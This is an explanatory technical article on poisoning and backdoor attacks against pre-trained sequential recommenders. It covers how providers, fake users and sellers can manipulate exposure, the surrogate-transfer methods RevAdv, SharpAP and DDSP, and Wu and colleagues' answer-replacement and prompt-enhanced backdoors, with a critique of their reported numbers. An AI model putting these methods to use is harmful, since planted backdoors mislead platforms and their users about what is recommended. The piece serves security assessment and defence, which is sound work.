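# Attacks on pre-trained recommendation models and how they carry over to sequential recommenders

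## How sequential recommenders are pre-trained and reused

A recommender system ranks the items of a catalogue for each user, such as the products in an online shop, the articles on a news site or the clips on a video service. A sequential recommender takes the items that a user has clicked or bought, oldest first, and ranks the items likely to come next. A company can train such a model from scratch on its own records, or build on parts that someone else has trained, such as the weights of a sequence model, an encoder that turns text or images into numbers, a scheme of item codes, or a language model.

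These pre-trained components save data and computing time, but they also give attackers another way to manipulate recommendations. Earlier research on recommender security dealt with the platform, which serves the recommendations, and the users, whose behaviour it learns from. In *Attacking Pre-trained Recommendation*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2023) describe a third role that pre-training adds, the provider, which trains and releases the component. Attacks usually aim at promotion, which means getting a chosen item (the target item) into more people's recommendation lists. One tampered component could promote the item on every platform that adopts it. How far the effect spreads depends on which parts the platforms share and how much of them they retrain.

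### From a history to a ranked list

Suppose a customer of an outdoor shop bought a tent, a sleeping bag, a camping stove and a gas canister, in that order. The recommender has to rank every item in the catalogue by how likely the customer is to buy it next. To train it, nobody needs to label any data. The model learns to predict the sleeping bag from the tent, the stove from the tent and sleeping bag, and the canister from the first three items, so one history of four items yields three training examples. This task is called next-item prediction, and it is the simplest case of self-supervised learning, in which the right answers come from the data itself.

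*Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (Kang and McAuley, 2018) introduced SASRec, a sequential recommender that uses a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. SASRec remains a common base model. Wu and colleagues ran their attacks on it, and *User-Adaptive Fusion of Multiple Foundation Models for Recommender Systems* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) still built on it.

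SASRec keeps one vector, a list of perhaps 64 numbers, for every item in the catalogue. For the camping customer it looks up four vectors and adds a position vector to each, so that a tent bought first differs from a tent bought last. A self-attention layer then mixes them:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here Q, K and V are three learned linear transformations of the same input, and d is the length of the vectors. The product of Q and K measures how relevant each earlier item is to each position, the softmax turns those measures into weights that sum to one, and the output is a weighted average of the rows of V. A mask removes all links to later positions, since otherwise the model could see the item it has to predict. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately, and the default model stacks two such blocks. The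 output h at the last position summarises the whole history. The score of item i is the dot product of h and that item's vector, and sorting the scores gives the recommendation list.

The model represents a user only by their history, so the same weights can serve people who were never the provider's customers. Kang and McAuley tried adding a user vector and found no gain. They also used the same table of item vectors to read the history and to score candidates; using separate tables cut ranking accuracy by a fifth or more on all four of their datasets. Changing an item's vector therefore affects both how the model reads histories that contain the item and how it scores the item as a candidate.

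Training needs a loss function, and purchase records make that awkward. A purchase is a sign of interest, but the absence of one may mean dislike or may mean that the customer has not come across the item yet. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, pointed out that labelling every unbought item as a negative trains the model to predict zero for exactly the items it will later have to rank. Their alternative, Bayesian personalised ranking, works on pairs. For a user u, an item i that the user chose and an item j that the user did not choose, training maximises

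$$\sum_{(u,i,j)} \ln \sigma(\hat{x}_{ui}-\hat{x}_{uj}) - \lambda\lVert\Theta\rVert^{2}, \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where x̂ is the model's score, Θ stands for all its parameters, and the last term keeps the parameters small. In SASRec the score is the dot product described above. Say that after the tent, the sleeping bag and the stove, the model scores the gas canister at 2.0 and a ski helmet at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is 0.82, and the loss (the negative logarithm) is 0.20. With the two scores swapped, the loss is 1.70 and the correction to the parameters is about four and a half times as strong. Only the difference between the scores counts, and training lifts whichever item stands in the place of the answer. SASRec's original loss, binary cross-entropy, judges each score by itself against one randomly drawn negative per step; Wu and colleagues trained their version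 with BPR.

### How to read HIT@N and NDCG@N

The standard test hides the last item of each history. For the camping customer, the tester hides the gas canister, gives the model the first three items, and notes where the model ranks the canister. HIT@N is the share of test cases in which the item in question ranks in the top N. NDCG@N (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also gives more credit for higher ranks. With a single right answer at rank r, a test case scores 1/log₂(r+1) if r is at most N and 0 otherwise, and NDCG@N is the average over all cases.

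If four customers' hidden items rank 1st, 3rd, 8th and 40th, three are in the top ten, so HIT@10 is 0.75. Their NDCG@10 scores are 1, 0.5, 0.32 and 0, which average 0.45. At N = 5, the item ranked 8th no longer counts, so HIT@5 is 0.50 and NDCG@5 is 0.375.

Studies of attacks use the same formulas but replace the hidden item with the target item, so HIT@10 measures the target's exposure. In a catalogue of 130,000 items, a random list of ten contains a given item once in 13,000 cases, so an attack can multiply exposure from that baseline several hundredfold and still reach only a small share of users.

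Scores from different papers may also come from different tests. Kang and McAuley ranked the hidden item against only 100 randomly drawn others, so random guessing would give a HIT@10 of about 0.10. SASRec reached 0.49 on Amazon beauty products in this test. Later papers mostly rank against the full catalogue, so their much lower scores do not indicate worse models.

### What stands for an item, and what platforms can share

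#### A learned vector per ID

The original SASRec identifies each item by its row number in a table. The row's values start out random, and training adjusts them until they reflect who buys the item and what they buy before and after it. The values don't use the item's name, picture or price.

ID vectors carry over only where provider and platform have the same catalogue. Row 17 may hold a tent in one shop and a detective novel in another, and the vector learned for the tent does not describe the novel. *Towards Universal Sequence Representation Learning for Recommender Systems* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives mismatched ID vocabularies as the main obstacle to reusing such models. *Where to Go Next for Recommender Systems?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds that privacy concerns also usually keep platforms from pooling their IDs. Wu and colleagues assume a shared set of items, which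 they consider realistic for films, books and music because many services offer the same titles. Their results may not apply to a shop that sells its own goods under its own IDs.

New items are a problem even within one platform. *Are ID Embeddings Necessary?* (2024) notes in its tests on unseen products that an item absent from the training data has no learned vector. The platform has to retrain the model before it can rank the item sensibly.

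#### A vector from a text or image encoder

The alternative is to compute the item's vector from its content. A pre-trained text encoder processes the title and description, or an image encoder processes the photograph, and the output replaces the table row. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, call such systems ID-free and name UniSRec and MoRec as widely used examples.

Hou and colleagues' UniSRec encodes an item's text with the language model BERT. BERT's raw vectors work poorly for recommendation because they are unevenly distributed in the vector space, so UniSRec transforms them using x̃ = (x − b)W, where b and W are learned. It does this eight times in parallel and combines the results with weights that depend on the text, so food and films can be transformed differently. A Transformer then processes the sequence of item vectors, as in SASRec. None of these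 components depends on an item's row number, so a provider can hand over the encoder, the transformation layer and the Transformer together, and a platform with a completely different catalogue can run them.

Hou and colleagues tested that claim by pre-training a model on 1.36 million user histories from five Amazon categories and moving it to a British online retailer that shared no users or items with them. Using text alone, the model reached a HIT@10 of 0.145, against 0.146 for a SASRec trained from scratch on the retailer's own IDs. With the retailer's IDs added, it reached 0.154, about 3 per cent above the best competing method. The gain was far larger on a different Amazon category, Prime Pantry, where HIT@10 rose from 0.050 for SASRec to 0.069. Transfer between unrelated platforms therefore works, but in this experiment it improved accuracy only slightly.

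MoRec is the name that Yuan and colleagues give to any recommender that swaps the ID table for an encoder and leaves the rest of the architecture as it was. Their comparison turns on whether the platform goes on training the encoder. The figures are HIT@10 in per cent, with SASRec as the sequence model:

| Dataset and content | ID vectors | Frozen encoder | Frozen encoder plus extra trained layers | Encoder trained with the recommender |
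|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND, news titles | 17.71 | 13.93 | 16.66 | 18.23 |
| H&M, clothing photographs | 6.84 | 3.45 | 5.55 | 6.97 |
| Bili, video covers | 3.03 | 0.79 | 2.10 | 3.18 |

Fully trained encoders perform as well as ID vectors or slightly better. However, full training can take more than a hundred times the computation of an ID model, and Yuan and colleagues found no published case of a deployed recommender that used it. Large industrial systems commonly extract the vectors once and leave the encoder frozen. This matters for a security assessment because a frozen encoder reaches the platform's users exactly as the provider released it.

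#### A semantic ID

A third design turns the content vector into a short code, usually with a residual-quantised autoencoder (RQ-VAE). The RQ-VAE holds several codebooks, each a numbered list of reference vectors. It finds the entry in the first codebook nearest to the item's vector, subtracts it, finds the entry in the second codebook nearest to what remains, and so on. The tent might become 12-87-5 and the sleeping bag 12-87-31, sharing their first two numbers because their content is similar.

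Much as a language model generates text, the recommender reads the customer's history as a string of code tokens and generates the next item's code one token at a time. A beam search keeps several promising partial codes, and each finished code maps back to an item. *Multimodal Generative Recommendation for Fusing Semantic and Collaborative Signals* (2026) describes this as the basic difference from older models, which predict the next item's vector. In *AlignPoison*, a study of attacks on such recommenders through injected histories, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) trace the design to TIGER, a 2023 encoder-decoder system, and cite OneRec as an example now running on major short-video platforms. Their test system combines RQ-VAE codes with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model.

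A provider can share the content encoder, the codebooks and the decoder, but the decoder is of little use without its codebooks. Code 12 means "camping gear" only under the codebook that assigned it, so tokens have the same problem as row numbers. The difference is that a platform can use the provider's codebooks to assign codes to any catalogue with the same kind of content. If it builds its own codebooks instead, it has to train the decoder on the new codes.

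### Pre-training, and what the platform does afterwards

Besides next-item prediction, a model can be pre-trained on unlabelled histories with contrastive learning, in which it learns to place matching things close together and others further apart. UniSRec uses two forms of this. In the first, the model learns to place a history near its true next item and away from the other items in the same training batch, which come from several product categories. In the second, the provider copies a history, drops a few items or words from the copy, and trains the model to place it nearer to the original than other people's histories are. Contrastive learning commonly uses the InfoNCE loss, which has a weakness that fake users in the pre-training data can exploit.

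The provider then releases the weights. Wu and colleagues distinguish three things that a platform can do with them.

Direct use means running the pre-trained model unchanged, which suits a platform with very little data of its own. Wu and colleagues simulate this situation by splitting two Alibaba shopping datasets, assigning the more active users to the provider and those with fewer than ten interactions to the platform. In one dataset, AliEC, the provider has 8.9 million clicks and the platform has about 30,000.

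Fine-tuning continues the training on the platform's own histories and may change every weight, but the changes tend to be small. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, was ten times smaller when the platform fine-tuned the model than when the provider pre-trained it. Much of what the provider put into the weights can therefore survive fine-tuning.

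Prompt-tuning leaves the pre-trained weights Θ untouched and trains only a small generator. From a user's profile $A_u$, for instance age and gender, the generator produces a few vectors, and the platform places them in front of the history:

$$p_1,\dots,p_n=\text{Generator}(A_u), \qquad \hat{s}_u=\{p_1,\dots,p_n,v_1,\dots,v_t\}$$

For the camping customer, the model's input might be two learned vectors followed by the tent, the sleeping bag, the stove and the canister. This adapts the model to the platform's users with a fraction of the computation that fine-tuning needs, and it leaves all of the provider's weights unchanged.

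Many systems fall between these options. On a new platform, UniSRec keeps its Transformer fixed and retrains only the layer that transforms the text vectors. *PixRec* (2026) adapts a model that handles both images and text to next-item prediction with QLoRA, which trains small add-on matrices beside compressed, frozen weights. This needs only a single ordinary graphics card. "Fine-tuned" in a product description can therefore mean anything from retraining every weight to adjusting a single small layer, so an assessor has to ask which parts were retrained.

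### Designs of 2025 and 2026

Recent papers favour components from outside the recommender. *RecGPT* (2025) drops ID vectors and derives each item's representation from its text, so a new product needs only a description to be ranked. *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal Fusion for Cross-Domain Sequential Recommendation* (2025) keeps the IDs and adds image and title vectors from a frozen copy of CLIP, a widely used model that places pictures and text in a common space. Both are research systems, and they show what designers are building more than what large platforms run. The evidence here on deployment is limited to Zhang and colleagues' account of OneRec and related systems.

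Kim and colleagues go furthest in relying on other people's models. Their recommender uses four at once: text encoders from OpenAI and Google, and the image encoders SigLIP2 and Perception Encoder. All four stay frozen, partly because the weights of many such models are not public and partly because tuning several of them would cost too much. The platform trains a small projection for each encoder and one SASRec that all of them share. Each encoder yields its own score for an item, and the final score is a weighted sum,

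$$s_{ui}=\sum_{p}\alpha_{up}\,s^{(p)}_{ui}+\beta\,s^{(ID)}_{ui}$$

in which the weights α differ from user to user and an ordinary ID model contributes the last term. On Amazon toys this lifted HIT@20 from 5.4 per cent with the best single encoder to 6.5 per cent; on sports goods the rise was smaller, from 5.3 to 5.6. Because the ID term is always present, the results leave open whether newer frozen encoders have closed the gap to ID vectors that Yuan and colleagues measured in 2023.

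The choice of encoder also affects which users get good recommendations. For each encoder, Kim and colleagues identified the users whose next purchase appeared in the top 30, then compared these sets. In the sequential setting, the overlap between different encoders (shared users divided by all users in either set) averaged 0.46, against about 0.8 for two training runs of the same encoder. A platform that uses four encoders may also not depend on them equally. When the researchers trained the weights assigned to the encoders on recommendation accuracy alone, the weights often collapsed onto a single encoder for all users, and the researchers needed an extra penalty term to keep the others in use.

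## Deciding who could attack which shared component

The first step in an assessment is to identify who could tamper with the system, because that determines which component to examine and who can protect it. A platform that builds on a provider's model has four possible attackers.

| Attacker | What they can change | What they must know | Component that carries the effect | Who can defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
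| Dishonest provider | Training data, training procedure and released weights | Which items to promote and roughly how platforms will adapt the model | Any part of the release: sequence-model weights, encoder, codebooks | The platform |
| Fake users in the provider's data | Histories of accounts they control on a service that supplies the provider's data | Which service that is, and enough real histories to train a surrogate model | Pre-trained weights | The provider, by screening its data; the platform, by testing the weights |
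| Fake users in the platform's data | Histories of accounts they control on the platform | A sample of the platform's real histories | The parts that the platform trains itself | The platform |
| Seller who edits an item's text or images | Title, description and photographs of their own items | Some popular items to imitate, or the encoder itself | Text or image encoder | The platform, by screening content; the provider, by making the encoder harder to fool |

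### What each attacker can reach

A dishonest provider has the most power because it controls everything up to the model's release. But it does not see the platform's histories and has to guess how the platform will adapt the model.

Fake users can change only the histories of their own accounts, so who could carry out the attack depends largely on how many accounts it needs. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, assume fake accounts equal to 1 per cent of the real users, a common figure in this literature. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, point out that 1 per cent of a million users is 10,000 accounts, and that many sites limit registrations per device or IP address. They measured an effect with 0.05 per cent, or 500 accounts on a platform of that size, but did not test the attack on sequential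 models or against a platform's full set of anti-abuse systems. Wang and colleagues consider even 0.1 per cent unrealistic.

How the platform adapts the model also limits what fake users can do. If the platform runs the provider's weights unchanged, it does no training on its own data, so fake histories can't poison the model. Under prompt-tuning, fake histories can influence the prompt generator, and under full fine-tuning they can influence every weight. A platform that stops retraining to shut out fake users therefore depends entirely on what the provider put into the weights.

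A seller can attack a recommender without fake accounts by editing a product's content. Platforms commonly rely on sellers to supply product photographs, as *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020) notes, and sellers often write the descriptions too. In *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders* (2020), the attacker reaches the recommender through the pre-trained image encoder, editing a photograph so that the encoder misclassifies a product from a low-ranked category as one from a high-ranked category. New items have no interactions to poison, so *Beyond Covers and Titles* (2026) considers edited content the more immediate threat to them. In Wang and colleagues' attack, the seller rewrites only the item's text. This seller knows some popular items and gets limited feedback on rankings, but has no interaction data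 and no knowledge of the model.

Papers often describe an attacker's knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box, but they use these labels inconsistently. In *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018), a grey-box attacker knows the recommendation algorithm but not its parameters. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a grey-box attacker has all the real user data but knows nothing about the model. Stating exactly what the attacker knows is therefore safer than copying the label.

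### Why poisoned data and a dishonest provider need different defenders

A platform may be unable to tell whether a dishonest provider manipulated a model or fake users poisoned it. In both cases the model recommends certain items too often, and the platform cannot inspect the training data to find out why. Wu and colleagues assume that the provider and the platform cannot see each other's behaviour data, and they point out that the platform therefore cannot use methods that search the provider's dataset for malicious users.

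An honest provider can look for suspicious accounts in its training data, remove them and retrain the model, which benefits every platform that adopts the new version. A dishonest provider could run the same checks and publish a clean report, but it has no reason to remove its own manipulation, so its assurances about the data give no protection. The platform then has to test the weights on its own data, or retrain enough of them to weaken the manipulation's effect. Such tests are also useful when the provider is honest, since its screening may have missed some fake accounts.

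An intruder or employee who alters an honest provider's weights before release has nearly the same powers as a dishonest provider. But an honest provider has a strong incentive to look for the tampering and can compare the release with its own training records.

### Promotion, demotion and availability

Attackers can have goals other than promotion. A demotion attack pushes an item, such as a competitor's product, out of recommendation lists. An availability attack makes the whole recommender too inaccurate to be useful. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) associates general degradation with rivals of the platform, and promotion and demotion with individual product vendors.

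Xie and colleagues describe attacks on specific items as the most extensively studied category, and most of that work is about promoting items. One reason is that availability attacks, which make recommendations worse overall, are easy to detect. Wu and colleagues leave them out for this reason and because they consider them pointless against pre-trained models. A platform that measures accuracy before adopting a model would reject an inaccurate one, but it could accept one that recommends well and slightly favours a few items.

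The usual reason for leaving out demotion is that an attacker can push the target down by promoting other items. Fang and colleagues make this argument, as does *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024). It is right in principle, but demoting an item this way can take more work. To push an item from third place out of a top-ten list, the attacker has to lift eight other items above it, and different users may need different items. A dishonest provider could avoid this work by training the model to give the item low scores. An assessor who looks only for overexposed items would miss this attack.

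### Three effects that researchers call transfer

Papers on these attacks often claim that an attack "transfers", but the word can refer to three different effects, and an experiment that demonstrates one does not demonstrate the others.

Inheritance means that a platform takes on the manipulation along with the weights or encoder it reuses. An experimenter can demonstrate it by pre-training a clean model and a manipulated one, adapting both in the same way on a platform's clean data, and comparing how often they recommend the target item. Wu and colleagues came close to this with their provider backdoor, comparing a model trained only on the platform's data, a clean pre-trained model, and a manipulated model before and after fine-tuning. In the attack on all users, the fine-tuned manipulated model's HIT@10 for the target items was still about 85 times the clean model's on one dataset and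 225 times on the other. They did not report results for a fine-tuned clean model, so the effect of fine-tuning alone on exposure is unknown, but it is unlikely to account for a gap of that size.

Transfer from a surrogate means that an attack designed on one model also works on another. Only the poisoned data passes between the two models, which share no weights. The experimenter generates one set of fake histories on the surrogate, adds it to the training data of several different models, trains each one, and compares it with the same model trained without the fake histories.

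In the third effect, a seller edits an item's description or photograph once, and the item rises on every recommender that uses the same or a similar encoder. A test would replace the item's content without changing the models or their training data, then compare its rank before and after in recommenders that use the same encoder, related encoders, or only ID vectors. The edit has to be the same for every recommender, because an attacker who revises the text using feedback from each one is carrying out several separate attacks.

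These effects also fail under different conditions. Training from scratch on clean data removes an inherited backdoor but doesn't protect against an edited photograph if the platform keeps the encoder. An attack that plants fake users in the provider's data depends on two of the effects in succession. Histories designed on a surrogate must work on the provider's actual model, and the result must then survive the platform's adaptation. A publicly released model reduces the attacker's guesswork, because the attacker can download it and use it as the surrogate when targeting the provider's next version.

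### How well poison made on one model works on another

Xie and colleagues used RevAdv, an existing attack, to study transfer from a surrogate model. RevAdv alternates between training the surrogate on real and fake histories together and adjusting the fake histories so that the target items score higher for real users. The surrogate was WRMF, a matrix-factorisation model that scores an item by multiplying a user vector with an item vector. They used film ratings from MovieLens-1M, with five target films and 1 per cent as many fake users as real ones.

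The poison raised the targets' HIT@10 by 32 per cent on WRMF itself. On three other models the rise was smaller: 16 per cent on BPR, another matrix-factorisation model, and 22 and 18 per cent on LightGCN and SGL, which work on the graph of users and items. These figures are relative increases over the same model without the attack, not shares of users. The actual shares were small, as Xie and colleagues' HIT@20 results show. They count a hit when at least one of the five films appears in a user's top 20:

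| Victim model | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (the surrogate) | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% |
| BPR | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% |
| SGL | 1.71% | 1.96% | 2.29% |
| SimGCL | 1.52% | 2.03% | 2.34% |

Relative figures can mislead when the baselines differ this much. RevAdv produced a larger relative rise on SimGCL, another graph model, than on the surrogate, WRMF (34 per cent against 21 per cent), but the rise was only half a percentage point on SimGCL and 1.3 points on WRMF. In percentage points, the attack was weaker on every other model than on WRMF. When Xie and colleagues designed the attack on LightGCN instead, it became stronger on LightGCN (5.32 per cent) and weaker on WRMF (7.03 per cent), which supports their view that the poisoned data overfits to the model it was made on.

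Their remedy, SharpAP, designs the fake histories for a deliberately unfavourable version of the surrogate:

$$\min_{R^f}\ \max_{\lVert\theta^{\Delta}\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_{atk}(\theta^{*}+\theta^{\Delta}),\qquad \theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathcal{L}_{rec}(\theta;R)$$

Here R^f is the fake histories, R is all histories, real and fake, and θ* is the surrogate's parameters after normal training. The attack loss falls as the target items score higher. SharpAP shifts the parameters by θ^Δ, a small amount no larger than ε, in the direction that weakens the attack most, then improves the fake histories against the shifted model. The idea is that fake histories that still work after this shift should also work on the real victim, despite its differences from the surrogate.

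Xie and colleagues support the idea with a bound. If the victim's parameters θ^v lie within distance ε of the surrogate's, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{atk}(\theta^{v})\le\mathcal{L}_{atk}(\theta^{*})+\epsilon\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{atk}(\theta^{*})\rVert_2+\frac{L\epsilon^{2}}{2}$$

where L limits how quickly the slope of the attack loss can change. Ordinary attacks reduce only the first term on the right. SharpAP also reduces the second, so that the attack loses less when the parameters move.

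The paper states that adding SharpAP to RevAdv raises HIT@20 by 48 per cent on BPR and 27 per cent on WRMF, but those figures match its results only when the comparison is with no attack. The fair comparison is with RevAdv alone, over which SharpAP gains about 30 per cent on BPR, 5 on WRMF, 31 on LightGCN, 17 on SGL and 15 on SimGCL. SharpAP therefore helps most on models other than the surrogate, as intended. It does not make obscure items prominent. With unpopular target films, HIT@20 on BPR was 0.29 per cent without an attack, 0.41 with RevAdv and 0.48 with SharpAP.

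None of these victims is a sequential model, and the gains may not carry over to one. Xie and colleagues represent a fake user as an unordered set of items, while a sequential recommender learns from the order. Their bound also assumes a meaningful distance between the surrogate's parameters and the victim's, which they justify by noting that the models they consider all learn user and item vectors from the same data. SASRec has no user vectors and adds attention layers, so its parameters do not correspond to those of WRMF.

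Zhao and colleagues designed their attack, DDSP, on a SASRec surrogate trained on 10 per cent of the real interactions, then tested it on a full SASRec and on CL4SRec, a sequential recommender that also uses contrastive learning. With fake users at 1 per cent and one unpopular target item, HIT@10 on Amazon beauty products fell from 4.3 per cent on SASRec to 3.2 per cent on CL4SRec. It fell from 5.9 to 4.1 per cent on sports goods and from 4.7 to 4.3 per cent on toys. For a competing attack, CLeaR, it fell from 3.5 to 0.3 per cent on beauty products but only from 2.3 to 2.0 per cent on toys. An attack can therefore work on a sequential model other than the one it was designed on. How much weaker it becomes varies widely between datasets, so a result from one shop does not reliably predict the result in another.

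## Backdoors planted in the pre-trained model

A dishonest provider trains the real model, so it can check an attack before release, whereas an outsider has to design fake histories on a surrogate and cannot be sure they will work on the real model. The provider's main uncertainty is what the platform will do with the model after release. Wu and colleagues tested whether an attack still works after the platform starts using the model, and their experiment remains the most direct test of whether sequential recommenders inherit attacks. They designed one attack for platforms that run or fine-tune the released model and another for platforms that train their own prompts.

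### Swapping the right answer

The first attack, basic replacement, changes the answers in the provider's training data. For each training example, the provider checks whether any target items belong to the same category as the item the user chose next. If some do, then with probability r the provider replaces the true item with one of them, picked at random. Wu and colleagues set r to 0.5 in all their experiments.

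Suppose the target is a particular camping lantern, and a customer bought a tent, a sleeping bag, a stove and then a gas canister. In half of such cases, the provider trains the model to predict the lantern instead of the canister. The rest of the history comes from a real person, so the model still learns from natural behaviour, which Wu and colleagues wanted so that it would work for the platform's real users. Because the canister and the lantern share a category, the model also still learns that people who buy stoves want camping gear. Wu and colleagues wanted this so that ordinary recommendations would suffer little.

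The BPR loss explains why the swap is so effective. With SASRec's dot-product score, one step of gradient descent on an altered example moves the target's vector by

$$\Delta e_T=\eta\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\hat{x}_T-\hat{x}_j)\bigr)\,h$$

where η is the learning rate, h is the model's summary of the history and j is the negative item in the pair. (The formula leaves out the small regularisation term.) The target's vector moves towards h, and the steps are largest while the target still scores low. People with an interest in camping gear have similar summaries, so after enough steps the lantern scores well for all of them, including customers of a platform whose data the provider has never seen. Ordinary products can hardly compete. In a category of 500, each would be the right answer in only about one case out of a thousand on average, because the targets together take half the cases. Fake users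 could not do this, because they can add histories but cannot rewrite other people's.

When this attack is aimed at all users, it needs no trigger, so it is only loosely a backdoor. To reach a chosen group, such as men, the provider swaps answers only in that group's histories, and group membership becomes the trigger. But SASRec has no input for gender or age, so women whose histories resemble men's will see the target items too.

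### Getting the platform's own prompts to activate the attack

Prompt-tuning gives the model the input it was missing, since the prompts are generated from the user's profile and let it tell men from women directly. A provider that supplies both the model and the prompt generator can train them together on altered data.

More often, the platform trains its own prompts on private data, and the provider knows neither the data nor the resulting vectors. Wu and colleagues state that joint training is ineffective in this case, though they give no figures. This is probably because training a model and a generator together can produce any signal for "man", and nothing makes the platform's separately trained prompts contain the same one. The second attack, which they call prompt-enhanced, addresses this in three steps.

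1. The provider pre-trains a clean model on its own data. It needs an ordinary model first, because prompts trained on a manipulated one would adapt to the manipulation.
2. It freezes that model and trains a prompt generator on its own users. These prompts stand in for the ones that the platform will later produce.
3. It freezes the generator and trains the model further, swapping answers in the target group's histories. Since the prompts can no longer change, the model has to learn to react to prompts of the kind that an honest platform would train.

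The provider then releases only the model. The platform trains new prompts on clean data, and the attack works if these prompts resemble the provider's closely enough. The instructions Wu and colleagues published with their code follow the same sequence, with the platform's tuning as a fourth step.

### The experiment

In both of their Alibaba datasets, Wu and colleagues gave the provider and the platform separate users but the same catalogue.

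| | CIKM | AliEC |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the catalogue | 130,000 | 109,000 |
| Provider's users and clicks | 60,000 and 2 million | 98,000 and 8.9 million |
| Platform's users and clicks | 31,000 and 200,000 | just over 6,000 and 30,000 |
| Target group in the group attack | men | users aged 20 to 30 |

They picked 300 target items at random. The table shows the targets' exposure when the attack aims at all users, in the units of the paper:

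| Model | CIKM HIT@5 | CIKM HIT@10 | AliEC HIT@5 | AliEC HIT@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the platform's data | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Clean pre-trained model | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| Replacement attack | 0.649 | 1.323 | 0.789 | 1.656 |
| Replacement attack, then fine-tuning | 0.456 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.353 |

For the group attacks, HIT@10 was as follows:

| Model | CIKM, men | CIKM, others | AliEC, aged 20 to 30 | AliEC, others |
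|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pre-trained model | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Replacement attack | 1.798 | 0.610 | 0.671 | 0.288 |
| Replacement attack, then fine-tuning | 0.106 | 0.047 | 0.660 | 0.284 |
| Prompt attack, provider's prompts | 3.056 | 0.017 | 3.303 | 0.067 |
| Prompt attack, platform's own prompts | 1.586 | 0.151 | 1.267 | 0.116 |

The replacement attack reached its intended group but also strongly affected other users. Wu and colleagues measure this spillover as the ratio of the targets' exposure in the group to their exposure among other users, averaged over HIT and NDCG at 5 and 10, so a higher ratio means less spillover. The ratio was 3.1 on CIKM and 2.4 on AliEC, which is consistent with a model that can only guess the group from clicks. With the platform's own prompts, it rose to 11.1 and 10.8. The provider did not see the platform's data or prompts in that test,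 so the result is the strongest evidence in the paper that a group backdoor can pass to a platform.

When the provider also supplied the prompts, the ratio was 51.2 on AliEC. The paper reports 44.6 on CIKM, but that figure is unreliable. For users outside the target group, the table lists a HIT@10 of 0.017 and a HIT@5 of 0.072, but HIT@10 can't be lower than HIT@5 because any item in the top five is also in the top ten. The NDCG@10 of 0.0 for the same users is impossible for the same reason. HIT@5 and NDCG@5 don't contradict each other, and both give a ratio of about 20.

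Compared with the provider's prompts, the platform's own prompts roughly halved the targets' exposure in the group on CIKM and cut it by more than 60 per cent on AliEC. Part of this drop may be an unintended defence, because the platform trains its prompts to predict what people really clicked on, which favours prompts that keep the targets' exposure low. The provider also trained the model differently in the two versions of the attack, so the figures do not isolate this effect.

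### How much of a recommendation list the targets take

The paper does not state the unit of these figures. The most plausible reading is that each one is an average percentage per target item. A HIT@5 of 0.649 would then mean that the average target appeared in the top five of 0.649 per cent of users. With 300 targets, the average top five contained

$$300\times 0.00649 = 1.9$$

target items, so the attack took almost two of the five places. This is an inference, but it can be checked against the largest possible values. Ten places shared among 300 items allow an average HIT@10 of at most 10/300, or 3.333 per cent. The prompt attack on AliEC with the provider's prompts reached 3.303, which means that targets filled 9.9 of the ten places. Its other three results are just as close to their limits:

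| Measure | Published value | Highest possible value (per cent) | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIT@5 | 1.649 | 1.667 | 99% |
| NDCG@5 | 0.972 | 0.983 | 99% |
| HIT@10 | 3.303 | 3.333 | 99% |
| NDCG@10 | 1.499 | 1.515 | 99% |

The clean model's results provide a second check on whether the scores are percentages or fractions. Across a catalogue of 130,000 items, HIT@10 has to average 10/130,000, or 0.0077 per cent, so randomly picked targets should score somewhere near that. The clean model's score of 0.004 on CIKM is close to this average if it is a percentage. If it is a fraction, it equals 0.4 per cent, which is about fifty times too high.

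The published instructions for the code do not define the measure, so they do not settle what the figures mean. The code builds on *ReChorus*, a research framework that prints hit rates as fractions of one. Such a rate cannot exceed 1, so Wu and colleagues must have rescaled or added up the output to get 3.303. If the figures were instead the average number of targets in a list, the AliEC attack would fill 3.3 of every ten places, and the match with all four limits would be a coincidence.

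On the percentage reading, the average top ten contained this many target items:

| Attack | CIKM | AliEC |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean pre-trained model) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Replacement, all users | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Replacement, all users, then fine-tuning | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Prompt attack on a group, platform's own prompts | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Prompt attack on a group, provider's prompts | 9.2 | 9.9 |

Wu and colleagues describe the increase as "hundreds of times". This is true of the replacement attack on all CIKM users, which raised HIT@10 about 330-fold over the clean model. On AliEC, the attack raised HIT@10 about 100-fold and HIT@5 about 80-fold. Wu and colleagues also report a gain of more than 300 times for the prompt attack with the platform's own prompts. This is true on CIKM, but on AliEC the gain was 66-fold at HIT@5 and 79-fold at HIT@10.

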